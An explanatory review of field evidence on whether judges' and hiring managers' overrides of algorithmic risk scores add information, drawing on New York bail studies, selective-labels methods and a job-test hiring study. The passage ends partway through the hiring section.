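# Do human overrides of algorithmic recommendations add information? The field evidence

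## What an override is and when it adds information

In many courts, hospitals, companies and public agencies, an algorithm recommends a decision and a person makes the final one. A bail judge, for example, may receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again before trial, along with a recommendation to release or detain. An override is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. A harsh override goes against a favourable recommendation, as when a judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, a manager rejects an applicant who did well on a test, or a caseworker investigates a family with a low risk score. A lenient override goes against an unfavourable recommendation by releasing the defendant, accepting the applicant or leaving the family alone.

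Overrides are frequent. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city detained about 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases decided without seeing it and in about a quarter of cases decided after seeing it, so showing the recommendation reduced disagreement only slightly.

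Overrides could make decisions better or worse. Researchers have known since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts with simple statistical formulas, that the formulas often predict better. But experts also see things that nobody has entered into a database. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the practical question is often whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm an institution could feasibly run, rather than whether humans or algorithms do better on average.

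### One defendant, several explanations

Angelova and colleagues reproduce a risk report of the kind judges in their city received. The defendant scored 4 out of 6 for new criminal activity and 5 out of 6 for failure to appear, and the algorithm recommended release on condition of reporting to pretrial services in person. A pretrial services officer urged a harsh override. The defendant was homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer noted a threat to the victim, a witness or the community and evidence of mental illness that might lead to harm, and added that the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges. Did the officer know something the score left out, or would detention have been a mistake?

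The officer may have had useful private information, meaning facts about a case that the human sees and the algorithm does not use. The evidence of mental illness may be such a fact. The pretrial release is a weaker example, because the scores already use a defendant's release status, so the officer may have counted at least part of it twice.

The override might also be an error. Some errors are noise, which is variation in human decisions that is unrelated to the outcome being predicted. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Other errors come from bias, which is a consistent mistake. For example, a judge may always treat probation status as a stronger warning than it is.

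Useful private information is often impossible to distinguish from noise by looking at the cue alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, lists expressions of remorse and gang tattoos among the case-specific facts that a judge can use and an algorithm cannot. It lists demeanour among the salient but weakly informative cues that produce noise. But a judge presumably reads remorse from demeanour. That helps if defendants who look remorseful behave better afterwards, which only outcome data can show.

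Finally, the person may care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A sentencing judge may weigh deterrence or retribution as well as the defendant's likely behaviour. By contrast, the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Even there, a judge might care much more about new violence than about missed hearings. Her overrides could then look like bad predictions of misconduct when she was mainly trying to predict violence.

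### Where to draw the line, and whom to put below it

Angelova and colleagues model a judge as forming her own estimate of each defendant's risk and releasing everyone below a personal cut-off. She can disagree with the algorithm about the cut-off, the estimates, or both. In a threshold disagreement, the human ranks cases in the same order as the algorithm but uses a different cut-off, while in a ranking disagreement the human orders the cases differently.

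Suppose ten defendants are numbered from the lowest score to the highest, and the algorithm would release the first eight. Only defendants 5, 8 and 10 would commit misconduct if released, meaning they would miss court or be arrested again. The algorithm's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, is then 2 in 8, or 25%.

Judge A releases the first seven. Her misconduct rate is 1 in 7, about 14%, which is lower than the algorithm's. This doesn't show skill at prediction, because anyone could have released the same seven people by moving the algorithm's cut-off down by one place. Judge A is stricter than the algorithm, and whether that is worth the extra detention depends on how a society weighs liberty against offences.

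Judge B also releases eight people, but she detains defendant 8 and releases defendant 9 in his place. The misconduct rate among those she releases is 1 in 8, or 12.5%, half the algorithm's. She would have done worse than the algorithm if defendant 9 had been dangerous and defendant 8 harmless. Only her choice tests predictive knowledge, because moving the cut-off could not reproduce it.

The result of one swap could be luck, but luck averages out over many swaps, and if the score is any good, the judge starts at a disadvantage. If the score correctly puts the risk at 30% for people in eighth place and 36% for people in ninth, a judge who swaps them for no good reason adds, on average, six cases of misconduct per hundred swaps. She needs information the score lacks to break even.

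This is why Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, the share of defendants released before trial. Write $M_j$ for the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ releases. Write $M_{s(j)}$ for the misconduct rate under the algorithm alone, a hypothetical policy of following the algorithm in every case, with the cut-off set so that the same share go free. The measure is

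$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

The measure is zero for Judge A, however often she overrides, and negative for Judge B, because her ranking was better. It assumes that the judge and the algorithm are trying to predict the same thing, which is more plausible in bail than in sentencing or college admissions, where several goals are legitimate at once.

### What "adds information" means

Alur and colleagues give a definition that does not depend on any release rate. Let $X$ be the algorithm's inputs, $D$ the human decision and $Y$ the outcome. The decision adds information if, for at least some values of $X$,

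$$P(Y=1 \mid X, D) \neq P(Y=1 \mid X).$$

Among defendants who are identical in $X$, the inputs the algorithm uses, a judge's decisions add information if those she detains and those she releases pose different risks, and add nothing if the risks are the same. A difference means that her decisions track something outside $X$, which no algorithm confined to $X$ could fully replicate. A judge who copies the recommendation adds nothing by this standard, since the recommendation is a function of $X$. Alur and colleagues use this definition to build a statistical test that swaps decisions between matched cases.

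In bail decisions, the outcome $Y$ has to mean what the defendant would do if released. If $Y$ were just the recorded outcome, detention would "predict" good behaviour by preventing misconduct, and any judge would seem informed. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not handle decisions that change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the framework to college advisers, whose job is to change student outcomes. It makes the more modest claim that a link between action and outcome, given $X$, is a necessary condition for expertly targeted action.

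Researchers sometimes test whether a person's decisions add information to the algorithm's score rather than to its inputs, and decisions can do the first without doing the second. Suppose a crude score gives one point for a past missed hearing and one for a pending charge, and 200 defendants have exactly one point. Of the 100 with a missed hearing, 40 would commit misconduct if released; of the 100 with a pending charge, 20 would. A judge who detains the first group and releases the second adds information to the score, because the defendants she detains are twice as risky as those she releases with the same score. She adds none to the inputs, because a score that gave two points for a missed hearing would separate the groups just as she does.

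Scores like this are common. Many pretrial algorithms are deliberately simple, and in the mid-Atlantic city the 73-point scale for failure to appear, which starts at 0, is reduced to six levels before a judge sees it. Judges also receive the full list of factors behind the score, so an attentive judge could improve on the displayed number without any information the algorithm lacked. That improvement would be real, but it is a stronger reason to improve the score than to give judges discretion.

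### Informed and still less accurate

It is tempting to assume that a person who adds information must improve the decisions. Alur and colleagues show why not with a stylised model. The outcome is the sum of a recorded factor $X$, an unrecorded factor $U$ and some randomness. The algorithm uses only $X$, and predicts $X$. The expert sees both factors but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own:

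$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{sign}(X) + \mathrm{sign}(U) + \text{noise}.$$

If $X$ is 10, $U$ is −1, and all random terms are zero, the outcome is 9. The algorithm predicts 10. The expert predicts 0, although she alone knew about $U$. A second expert who never sees $U$ would also predict badly, so we may not be able to tell from accuracy alone which expert has information to add.

The same thing happens with decisions. Suppose an algorithm sorts 200 defendants into a low-risk hundred, of whom 10 would commit misconduct if released, and a high-risk hundred, of whom 50 would. It recommends releasing the low-risk group and detaining the rest. A judge also releases 100 people, but with 30 overrides in each direction:

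| Algorithm's group | Judge's decision | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Release | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| Low risk | Detain (harsh override) | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| High risk | Release (lenient override) | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| High risk | Detain | 70 | 41 | 59% |

Within each group, the people she detains are much riskier than the people she releases, so her decisions add information. Yet 13 of the people she releases commit misconduct, compared with 10 under the algorithm alone. The 30 people she releases from the high-risk group are less risky than that group's average (30% compared with 50%), but they are still riskier than the 30 low-risk people she detains in their place.

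Her overrides contain both information and error. If she had picked her 60 overrides at random, the expected number of misconduct cases would have been 22, 12 more than under the algorithm. Her knowledge lets her avoid 9 of those 12. She still ends up with 3 more cases than the algorithm because she overrides far more often than her knowledge can support.

Whether a court can use the judge's knowledge without the noise depends on how many people it wants to release. If it releases 100, it does best to ignore the judge, because both low-risk rows in the table are safer than either high-risk row. If it releases 130, taking the low-risk group plus 30 high-risk defendants drawn at random, it would expect 25 cases of misconduct. If it instead took the 30 high-risk defendants whom the judge favours, it would see 19. Alur and colleagues accordingly treat information beyond $X$ as a necessary condition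 for a human and an algorithm to do better together than either alone, but whether they do better depends on how an institution combines them.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Ben-Michael and colleagues separate three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human with an algorithm's recommendation, and an algorithm alone. Comparing the first two measures whether the tool helps, while comparing the last two measures whether discretion helps. Suppose the judge in the table, without the score, would have released 100 people, with 18 cases of misconduct among them. The tool then prevented 5 cases, but her overrides still led to 3 more than the algorithm alone would have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may also outperform judges on its own yet fail to improve their decisions when used as advice, for instance because they routinely ignore it.

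Comparing the cases where someone overrode the algorithm with the cases where someone followed it doesn't measure that person's skill, though everyday arguments often rely on this comparison. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than defendants released in line with a recommendation. A useful score would produce such a gap even if the judges had chosen well, because the algorithm had already placed the overridden defendants in the riskier group. The same applies to the 24-point gap in the table, 30% against 6%. A better test of the judge's skill is to compare the 30 people she released against the recommendation with the 30 she detained against it, where the rates are 30% and 20%.

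Real court records could not provide that 20%, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a hearing or offend in the community. The records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, which Ben-Michael and colleagues and others call the selective labels problem.

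## Bail in New York City and the problem of unseen outcomes

The best-known attempt to work around the missing outcomes uses bail decisions from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the city's records and compared its choices with the judges'. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

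This algorithm did not exist when the judges made their decisions, so none of them was overriding it. They had only a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which covered things like whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and open criminal cases, and they seem to have given it modest weight. The study therefore compares the judges' ranking of defendants with the algorithm's. That still bears on overrides, because the New York data give some idea of how much judges know that a score misses. But a judge who has seen a good score might depart from it more or less wisely than these rankings suggest.

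Missing outcomes also occur outside the courts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

### Harsh overrides leave no outcomes

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 880 of them and detains the other 120, and these detentions are harsh overrides. Of the 880 released defendants, 132 (15%) commit misconduct. Were the 120 detentions wise?

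The court's records cannot settle this. If none of the 120 would have committed misconduct, releasing all 1,000 defendants would have led to 132 cases, a rate of 13.2%. If all 120 would have, it would have led to 252 cases, or 25.2%. The records would be the same whether the judge was right to jail all 120, some of them or none.

If the judge had chosen the 120 by lottery, the remaining 880 would have had, on average, the same misconduct rate as the full 1,000. Her choices beat a lottery only if the full group's rate would have been above 15% had everyone been released. For that to be true, more than 18 of the 120 would have committed misconduct if released, since $(132 + 18)/1{,}000 = 15\%$, making the people she detained riskier as a group than the people she released. A lottery is a low bar, and the fairer comparison is with detaining the 120 people who have the highest scores among the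 1,000.

Lenient overrides are easier to assess. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining another 200 people, and the judge releases 100 of them, of whom 30 commit misconduct. Following the algorithm for those 100 would have prevented 30 cases of misconduct and jailed 70 people who committed none. Both numbers are known because the records show what all 100 did. The records can't show what the other 100 would have done if released, so we don't know whether she released the safer half.

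### Borrowing outcomes from similar defendants

The simplest remedy is imputation, which assigns each detained defendant the outcome rate of similar defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues used it for their main estimates and describe the procedure in detail in their 2017 working paper.

Of about 1.46 million arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013, 758,027 led to a decision about release before trial. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. Under state law, as the working paper describes it, bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

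The simulation ranked defendants in a test sample by predicted risk and "released" the safest 73.6%, the same share as the judges. It used the actual outcomes of those the judges had also released, and filled in the rate for similar released defendants where the judges had detained someone. Missed court dates fell by about a quarter. The algorithm could also match the judges' rate of missed dates while detaining 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%.

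Private information can badly distort this calculation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but the data do not record. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and 20 of them have the tattoo. The judge detains those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. Imputation assigns the 20 the same 10% rate, so it predicts 10 missed court dates if the algorithm releases everyone. But if 12 of the tattooed defendants would have missed court, the true number is 20. The better the judge uses information missing from the data, the less her released defendants resemble her detained ones, and the more imputation overstates the algorithm's performance.

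De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often cannot deal with selective labels, even when judges have no private information. One reason is that if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants whose outcomes could be used for imputation. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. That may help in training an algorithm, but treating agreement as a sign of the right answer would be a poor way to find out whether the experts were right.

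Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried five ways of handling the unseen outcomes of denied-bail cases in Pennsylvania data, with three types of machine-learning model. Each way relied on unverifiable assumptions, and the choice among them sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

### The riskiest defendants

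Only part of the simulated gain depends on imputed outcomes. At a fixed release rate, replacing the judges' choices with the algorithm's means detaining some people the judges released and releasing an equal number they detained. Outcomes have to be imputed only for the second group. Kleinberg and colleagues found that most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom the judges had released.

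The algorithm predicted an average 62.6% risk of missing court for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of these defendants. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, 62.7% were arrested again, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery.

Kleinberg and colleagues also note that released defendants behaved much as the algorithm predicted at all levels of risk, and take this as a sign that judges had not spotted hidden reasons to trust the people they released. This inference seems weak because the researchers trained the algorithm on released defendants, so its predictions should match those defendants' behaviour whether or not judges had private information. Even if the jailed half of the riskiest group would have missed court 90% of the time, the match would be just as good.

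Judges may also release such risky people because they dislike jailing anyone who has not been convicted, and so detain only those above a very high cut-off for risk. They would then disagree with the algorithm about the threshold, which is not evidence that they predict badly. Distinguishing reluctance from bad prediction requires knowing whom judges detain when they become stricter. A judge who ranks people well but is reluctant to detain should start with the riskiest of those she would otherwise release.

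### Contraction

A judge's own caseload doesn't show what she would have done with a different cut-off, but her colleagues' caseloads give an approximation. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges who hear similar cases.

Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 120 miss court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 comparable cases and releases 800, of whom 100 miss court. Suppose the algorithm then detains the 100 people with the highest scores among the lenient judge's 900 releases. The outcomes of all 900 are known, so researchers can count how many of those 100 missed court without imputing anything. If 35 did, the algorithm would release 800 people, of whom 85 missed court, which is 15 fewer than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

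Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to five groups of New York judges, sorted by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower, and its rate of missed court appearances was 9.9% lower. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of additional defendants to detain from those the most lenient group released, the rate of missed appearances would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by raising the detention rate only 2.8 percentage points. On average across the four stricter groups, the algorithm needed 48.2% as many additional detentions as the judges to achieve the same reduction.

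The reason is that only about a third of the stricter judges' additional detentions came from the riskiest 12% of defendants, although all of them could have. The rest were spread over people with lower scores, so the disagreement is about ranking as well as cut-offs.

Contraction tests a combination of lenient judges and an algorithm, because the 17.1% of defendants whom the lenient judges detained stay detained throughout. The combination may have done well because those judges were unusually good at spotting hidden danger, rather than because of the algorithm. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on the lenient group's releases and used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges released. If the lenient judges were better at spotting hidden danger, the people released by stricter judges should have behaved worse than predicted. The predictions were about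 right for every group, at all levels of risk.

This check says something about the stricter judges too, which matters more for the question of overrides. Take 100 defendants with the same predicted risk. Lenient judges release 90, and 18 of them miss court, or 20%. A stricter judge would release only 70 of the same people. If she has useful private information, the extra 20 she detains should include a disproportionate share of the 18. Suppose they include 10. Then only 8 of her 70 releases miss court, or 11%, and the model trained on the lenient group would overpredict her rate by a wide margin. The New York data show no such gap. At a given score, the extra people whom stricter judges detained seem to have been about as risky as the people they released, so the extra detentions added little information to the score. (This assumes that stricter judges detain the same people as lenient ones,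 plus some more.)

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested for noise directly, by training a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, without data on how defendants behaved. This "predicted judge" follows the judges' usual pattern and leaves out whatever made them depart from it in a particular case, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's mood. If the departures reflected useful private information on balance, the real judges should do better than their predicted version. They did worse: detaining the people whom judges usually detain cut missed court appearances by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the second group of judges, with the same amount of detention. Ranking defendants by predicted risk would have cut them by 20.1%, so the predicted judge achieved about a third of the extra reduction available.

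Part of the predicted judge's advantage might come from averaging over many judges. But models of individual judges, each trained on one judge's caseload of at least 5,000, also outperformed the real judges. So the judges' case-by-case departures from these predictions did more harm than good, though they could still have reflected information that the judges used badly.

### Were the judges hearing the same cases?

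All of this requires the lenient and strict judges to have comparable caseloads. The researchers relied on quasi-random assignment, in which cases reach judges by rota or shift rather than by lottery, and each judge gets a similar mix. They compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 such groupings that had at least five judges, which held 56.5% of the sample. Within these groupings, defendants' recorded characteristics were not systematically related to the judge's leniency. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports similar checks on narrower groupings that also accounted for courtroom and shift, and reaches the same conclusion.

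These checks cover only what the data record. If lenient judges got defendants who were safer in some unrecorded way, contraction would make the algorithm look better than it is. The test of private information could also miss real insight. If stricter judges had such insight but also had harder cases, the two could offset each other, and the defendants they released would behave just as the lenient group's model predicts. There is no particular reason to expect an exact offset, but the test cannot rule it out.

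Judges may also differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with liability cases, in which judges see 600 negligent and 400 diligent people. One judge finds 59% of them liable, including 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent. Another finds 51% liable, including 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent. The first judge looks stricter, but she finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer diligent people, so a researcher who put the difference down to strictness would misread it.

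Contraction is less vulnerable to this than many methods because it compares total outcomes and allows judges to rank people differently. The inference about the extra 20 detentions in the example above is more vulnerable. The New York data are somewhat reassuring, since stricter groups of judges did not release more people than lenient groups at any level of predicted risk. But this compares averages, and two groups could detain the same share of people at each score while choosing different individuals.

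The bigger limitation is that New York had no extremely lenient group of judges. Contraction can evaluate release rates below 82.9%, but it provides no evidence about the defendants whom even the most lenient fifth of judges detained. Private information may well be strongest in those cases, such as when a judge hears of a packed suitcase or a threat to a witness. Researchers can extrapolate from the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody, as Angelova and colleagues did in the mid-Atlantic city, or they can ask how bad the missing outcomes could be.

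### Worst-case bounds

The judge in the earlier example released 880 of 1,000 people, and 132 of them committed misconduct. From her records alone, anywhere from none to all of her 120 detainees might have done the same if released. Now suppose a colleague with a comparable 1,000 cases releases 950 people, of whom 171 commit misconduct. Depending on how many of the colleague's 50 detainees would also have done so, each caseload contains between 171 and 221 people who would commit misconduct if released. Subtracting the 132 whom the first judge released leaves between 39 and 89 of her 120 detainees, or 33% to 74%, ignoring sampling error. Even the lowest figure is well above the break-even point of 15%, so her detentions beat a lottery whatever the colleague's detainees would have done.

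The comparison would have been less informative with a less lenient colleague. If the colleague had released 900 people, with 140 cases of misconduct, the same calculation would give a range of 8 to 108 of the 120, or 7% to 90%, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this reasoning to test their simulated gains. At each level of predicted risk, they assumed that the share of people released by the most lenient judges would behave as predicted. For everyone else, they tried higher and higher risks, up to the extreme case in which every person the lenient judges detained would have missed court. In that case, 58.3% of the reduction in missed court appearances remained, as did 44.2% of the reduction in detention. The algorithm would still reduce missed court appearances by about 14% at the same release rate, or detention by about 19%.

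This is the strongest evidence in the study that the gains are real. No judge predicts perfectly, so the algorithm must do better than in the extreme case, provided the caseloads were comparable. The study also repeated its main simulation with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties and estimated an 18.8% reduction in misconduct at the same release rate. That estimate has much weaker support, because those data don't identify the judges and so the study could not compare lenient judges with strict ones.

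More recently, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what can be learned without any assumption about how judges select people. They study the frontier of algorithms that no alternative can beat on accuracy for two groups and on fairness between them at the same time. Because some outcomes are missing, an existing algorithm's place relative to that frontier is uncertain. The missing outcomes could be filled in endless ways, but they show that it is enough to check the one that makes the existing algorithm right every time. In that case, each person with a missing outcome would have offended if the algorithm recommends detention, and would not have if it recommends release. If the algorithm falls short of the frontier even then, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups,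 and no less fair, however the missing outcomes really turned out.

The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, counts all errors equally and defines fairness as similar decision rates in the two groups. It also excludes types of defendant for whom the records contain no outcomes, which is a problem for imputation too. Liu, Molinari and Velez can locate the frontier exactly only if they assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded traits. That assumption fails if a judge has useful private information. Their paper is a preliminary draft and has no empirical application yet. It compares algorithms with one another, so it cannot be used directly to evaluate a judge who sees things that no algorithm does.

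### Mistakes that private information cannot excuse

The judges may have seen or wanted something that the researchers missed. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests this objection by asking whether any private information, combined with any preferences within stated limits, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. If not, he concludes that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes.

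The logic is simple once the judge has a single cut-off for a given group of defendants. If her predictions are accurate, everyone she releases has a risk below the cut-off, given all she knows, and everyone she detains has a risk above it. This must hold for the averages too. Sort the group by recorded traits $x$, such as criminal history, and let $R=1$ stand for release, $R=0$ for detention and $Y=1$ for missing court. Then

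$$\max_x P(Y=1 \mid R=1, x) \;\leq\; \min_x \overline{P}(Y=1 \mid R=0, x),$$

where the bar marks the highest rate among her detainees that the lenient judges' records allow. The riskiest set of people she releases may not be riskier than the safest set she detains.

For example, suppose a judge releases half of the defendants in the riskiest tenth, and 45% of those released miss court. In the safest tenth she releases 90 out of 100, and 3 miss court. More lenient colleagues release 99 of a comparable 100, and 5 miss court. Even if the one they detained would also have missed court, the total is 6, so at most 3 of the 10 she detained would have done so. She has therefore jailed people with an average risk of at most 30% and released others with an average risk of 45%. Whatever she saw in the courtroom, she can't have predicted the risk of both groups accurately and applied a single cut-off.

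The main assumption is that a judge applies "one cut-off". Rambachan's method lets the cut-off vary only with certain recorded traits, which the researcher must name in advance. If age is on the list, the method allows for a judge who is more lenient with young defendants, but if marital status is unrecorded, it assumes she is more lenient with married defendants only in so far as marriage affects the risk of flight. Without some such restriction, preferences could explain any pattern of decisions. Under the restriction, a failed test means either that the judge mispredicts or that the list of traits was wrong.

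Rambachan and Ludwig explain the New York application, which covers the 25 busiest judges and 243,118 cases:

| Traits that may change the cut-off | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The corrected figures are safer because testing 25 judges will produce some failures by chance. They correspond to between five and eight judges, which is why the published claim is that at least 20% make systematic mistakes. The share rises to at least 64% when the outcome is any misconduct, including a new arrest.

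This count is much lower than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that the algorithm did better than every one of the 25 busiest judges, but the two findings are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues used imputation to estimate whether the judges or the algorithm would have done better. Rambachan assumes that judges saw whatever information could justify their decisions, so a judge can pass his test and still predict badly. Both studies use the same court data, so neither independently confirms the other.

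Where the estimates were informative, the judges who failed the test underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All the largest violations involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest tenths, and most involved Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six tenths, every judge passed.

Replacing all of the failing judges' decisions with a statistical rule improved results for most of the weights Rambachan and Ludwig gave to the harm of needless detention. Over a broad middle range of those weights, though, the rule did no better than the judges or did worse, at least when they assumed the worst about unseen outcomes. Rambachan finds a clearer benefit when an algorithm decides only the cases where judges make systematic mistakes. These results suggest that harsh overrides for very low scores and lenient overrides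 for very high ones deserve the most suspicion. They don't prove that judges had useful knowledge about cases with scores in the middle, because passing the test means only that private information could explain the decisions.

New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether judges make the same mistakes under the new rules.

### Outcomes other than missed court

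A judge who seems bad at predicting missed court dates may be considering the risk of new crime instead. New York judges were not supposed to consider that risk, at least in non-felony cases, but they may have done so anyway. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* limits the rule to those cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by simulating how arrests would change if a court ranked people by their risk of missing a hearing. At the judges' release rate, there would have been 11.1% fewer new arrests, 15% fewer for violent crime and 13.3% fewer for murder, rape or robbery. If judges had been accepting more missed hearings to improve public safety, they should have beaten the algorithm on at least one of these measures, but they did not. An algorithm trained on the most serious crimes would have reduced them by 57.3%. These figures again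 rely on imputed outcomes for people the judges detained.

The judges also did not seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial equality. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges detained and 90.1% of those the algorithm would detain. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic detainees at the judges' figures, almost all of the reduction in missed court appearances remained.

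Bail is also rarely a simple choice between release and jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists release without conditions, release under supervision, money bail and detention. If a risky defendant unexpectedly manages to pay bail, the judge misjudged the defendant's finances but may have judged the risk correctly. But Kleinberg and colleagues found the same problem among defendants released without having to pay bail, the riskiest 1% of whom missed court 59.2% of the time.

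Judges might also want to avoid jailing people who have jobs or families, but the New York data do not record these details. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore turn to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges moved towards the guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that they would not have done so if they had already been balancing risk against their other goals as they wished. This argument is only suggestive, because a judge may follow an official guideline because departing from it is awkward, even if she still thinks her own decision would have been better.

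## Hiring managers who make exceptions to a job test

Unlike the New York judges, who never saw the algorithm's predictions, hiring managers at 15 firms saw a test score for each applicant and were free to ignore it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that the managers who seemed to ignore the scores most hired workers who left sooner.

The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs. The researchers do not name the job, to protect the company that sold the test, but they compare it to data entry, call-centre work and grading standardised tests. Each worker does one task alone. The median worker leaves after 99 days, and the first few weeks are paid training, so the main measure of a good hire is how long the person stays (job tenure).

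Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. An algorithm based on earlier workers' answers and performance then rated applicants green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating alongside the résumé and interview, but let them hire whom they preferred. These managers were recruiters, who rarely supervised the people they hired.

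The firms introduced the test location by location, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while controlling for the month of hiring and lasting differences between locations. A pre-publication version, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), estimates that testing lengthened tenure by just over 25%. An earlier working paper, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), estimated about 15%. Because both estimates compare managers who had the score with managers who did not, they show that the score was useful and that managers made some use of it, but not whether managers would have done better to follow it more closely.

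### Counting exceptions

A manager makes an exception by hiring someone from a lower colour group while an applicant from a higher group goes unhired. When a yellow applicant is hired over a green one, for example, the manager makes a lenient override for the yellow applicant and a harsh override for the green one. The number of people hired stays the same, as in Judge B's swap of defendants 8 and 9, so an exception is a ranking disagreement rather than a threshold disagreement.

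Hoffman and colleagues count exceptions within an applicant pool, which consists of everyone a manager was considering for jobs at one location in one month. People stay in the pool for four months after applying unless someone hires them. Write $H$ for the number hired and $U$ for the number left unhired, with subscripts for green, yellow and red. The exception rate is

$$\text{Exception rate} = \frac{H_y U_g + H_r\,(U_g + U_y)}{\text{maximum possible number of exceptions}}.$$

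The numerator counts each yellow hire once for every unhired green, and each red hire once for every unhired green or yellow. The denominator is what that count would have been if the manager had filled her vacancies by hiring all the reds first, then the yellows.

Suppose a manager has three vacancies and ten applicants, of whom four are green, four yellow and two red. If she hired both reds and one yellow, she would be choosing each red over the four greens and the three remaining yellows, and the yellow over the four greens. That makes 18 exceptions, the maximum for this pool.

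| Whom she hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three greens | 0 | 0% |
| Two greens and a yellow | 2 | 11% |
| Two greens and a red | 6 | 33% |
| A yellow and two reds | 18 | 100% |

A manager who hired three applicants at random would average about 7.5 exceptions, a rate of 41%. Real managers averaged 22%, with a standard deviation across managers of about 10 percentage points. Most were clearly paying some attention to the test, since 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would produce.

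### What a high exception rate could mean

In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman explained that managers sometimes override recommendations when they believe they have additional information. The difficulty is to tell whether that belief is right. Hoffman and colleagues use a model in which a manager's satisfaction from hiring applicant $i$ is

$$U_i = (1-k)\,a_i + k\,b_i.$$

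Here $a_i$ is the applicant's value to the firm, and $b_i$ is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, such as a shared hobby or a misleadingly good impression in the interview. The weight $k$ ranges from 0, for a manager who cares only about the firm's interest and isn't misled by such impressions, to 1, for a manager who responds only to $b_i$. The manager observes $b_i$ and has an imperfect private signal of $a_i$.

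Two kinds of manager will make many exceptions in this model. One has a precise private signal and can recognise the yellow applicants who are better than their colour suggests. This manager should hire better workers than a less informed colleague. The other has a high $k$ and hires people for reasons unrelated to how well they will perform, so should hire worse workers than a colleague with the same information and a lower $k$.

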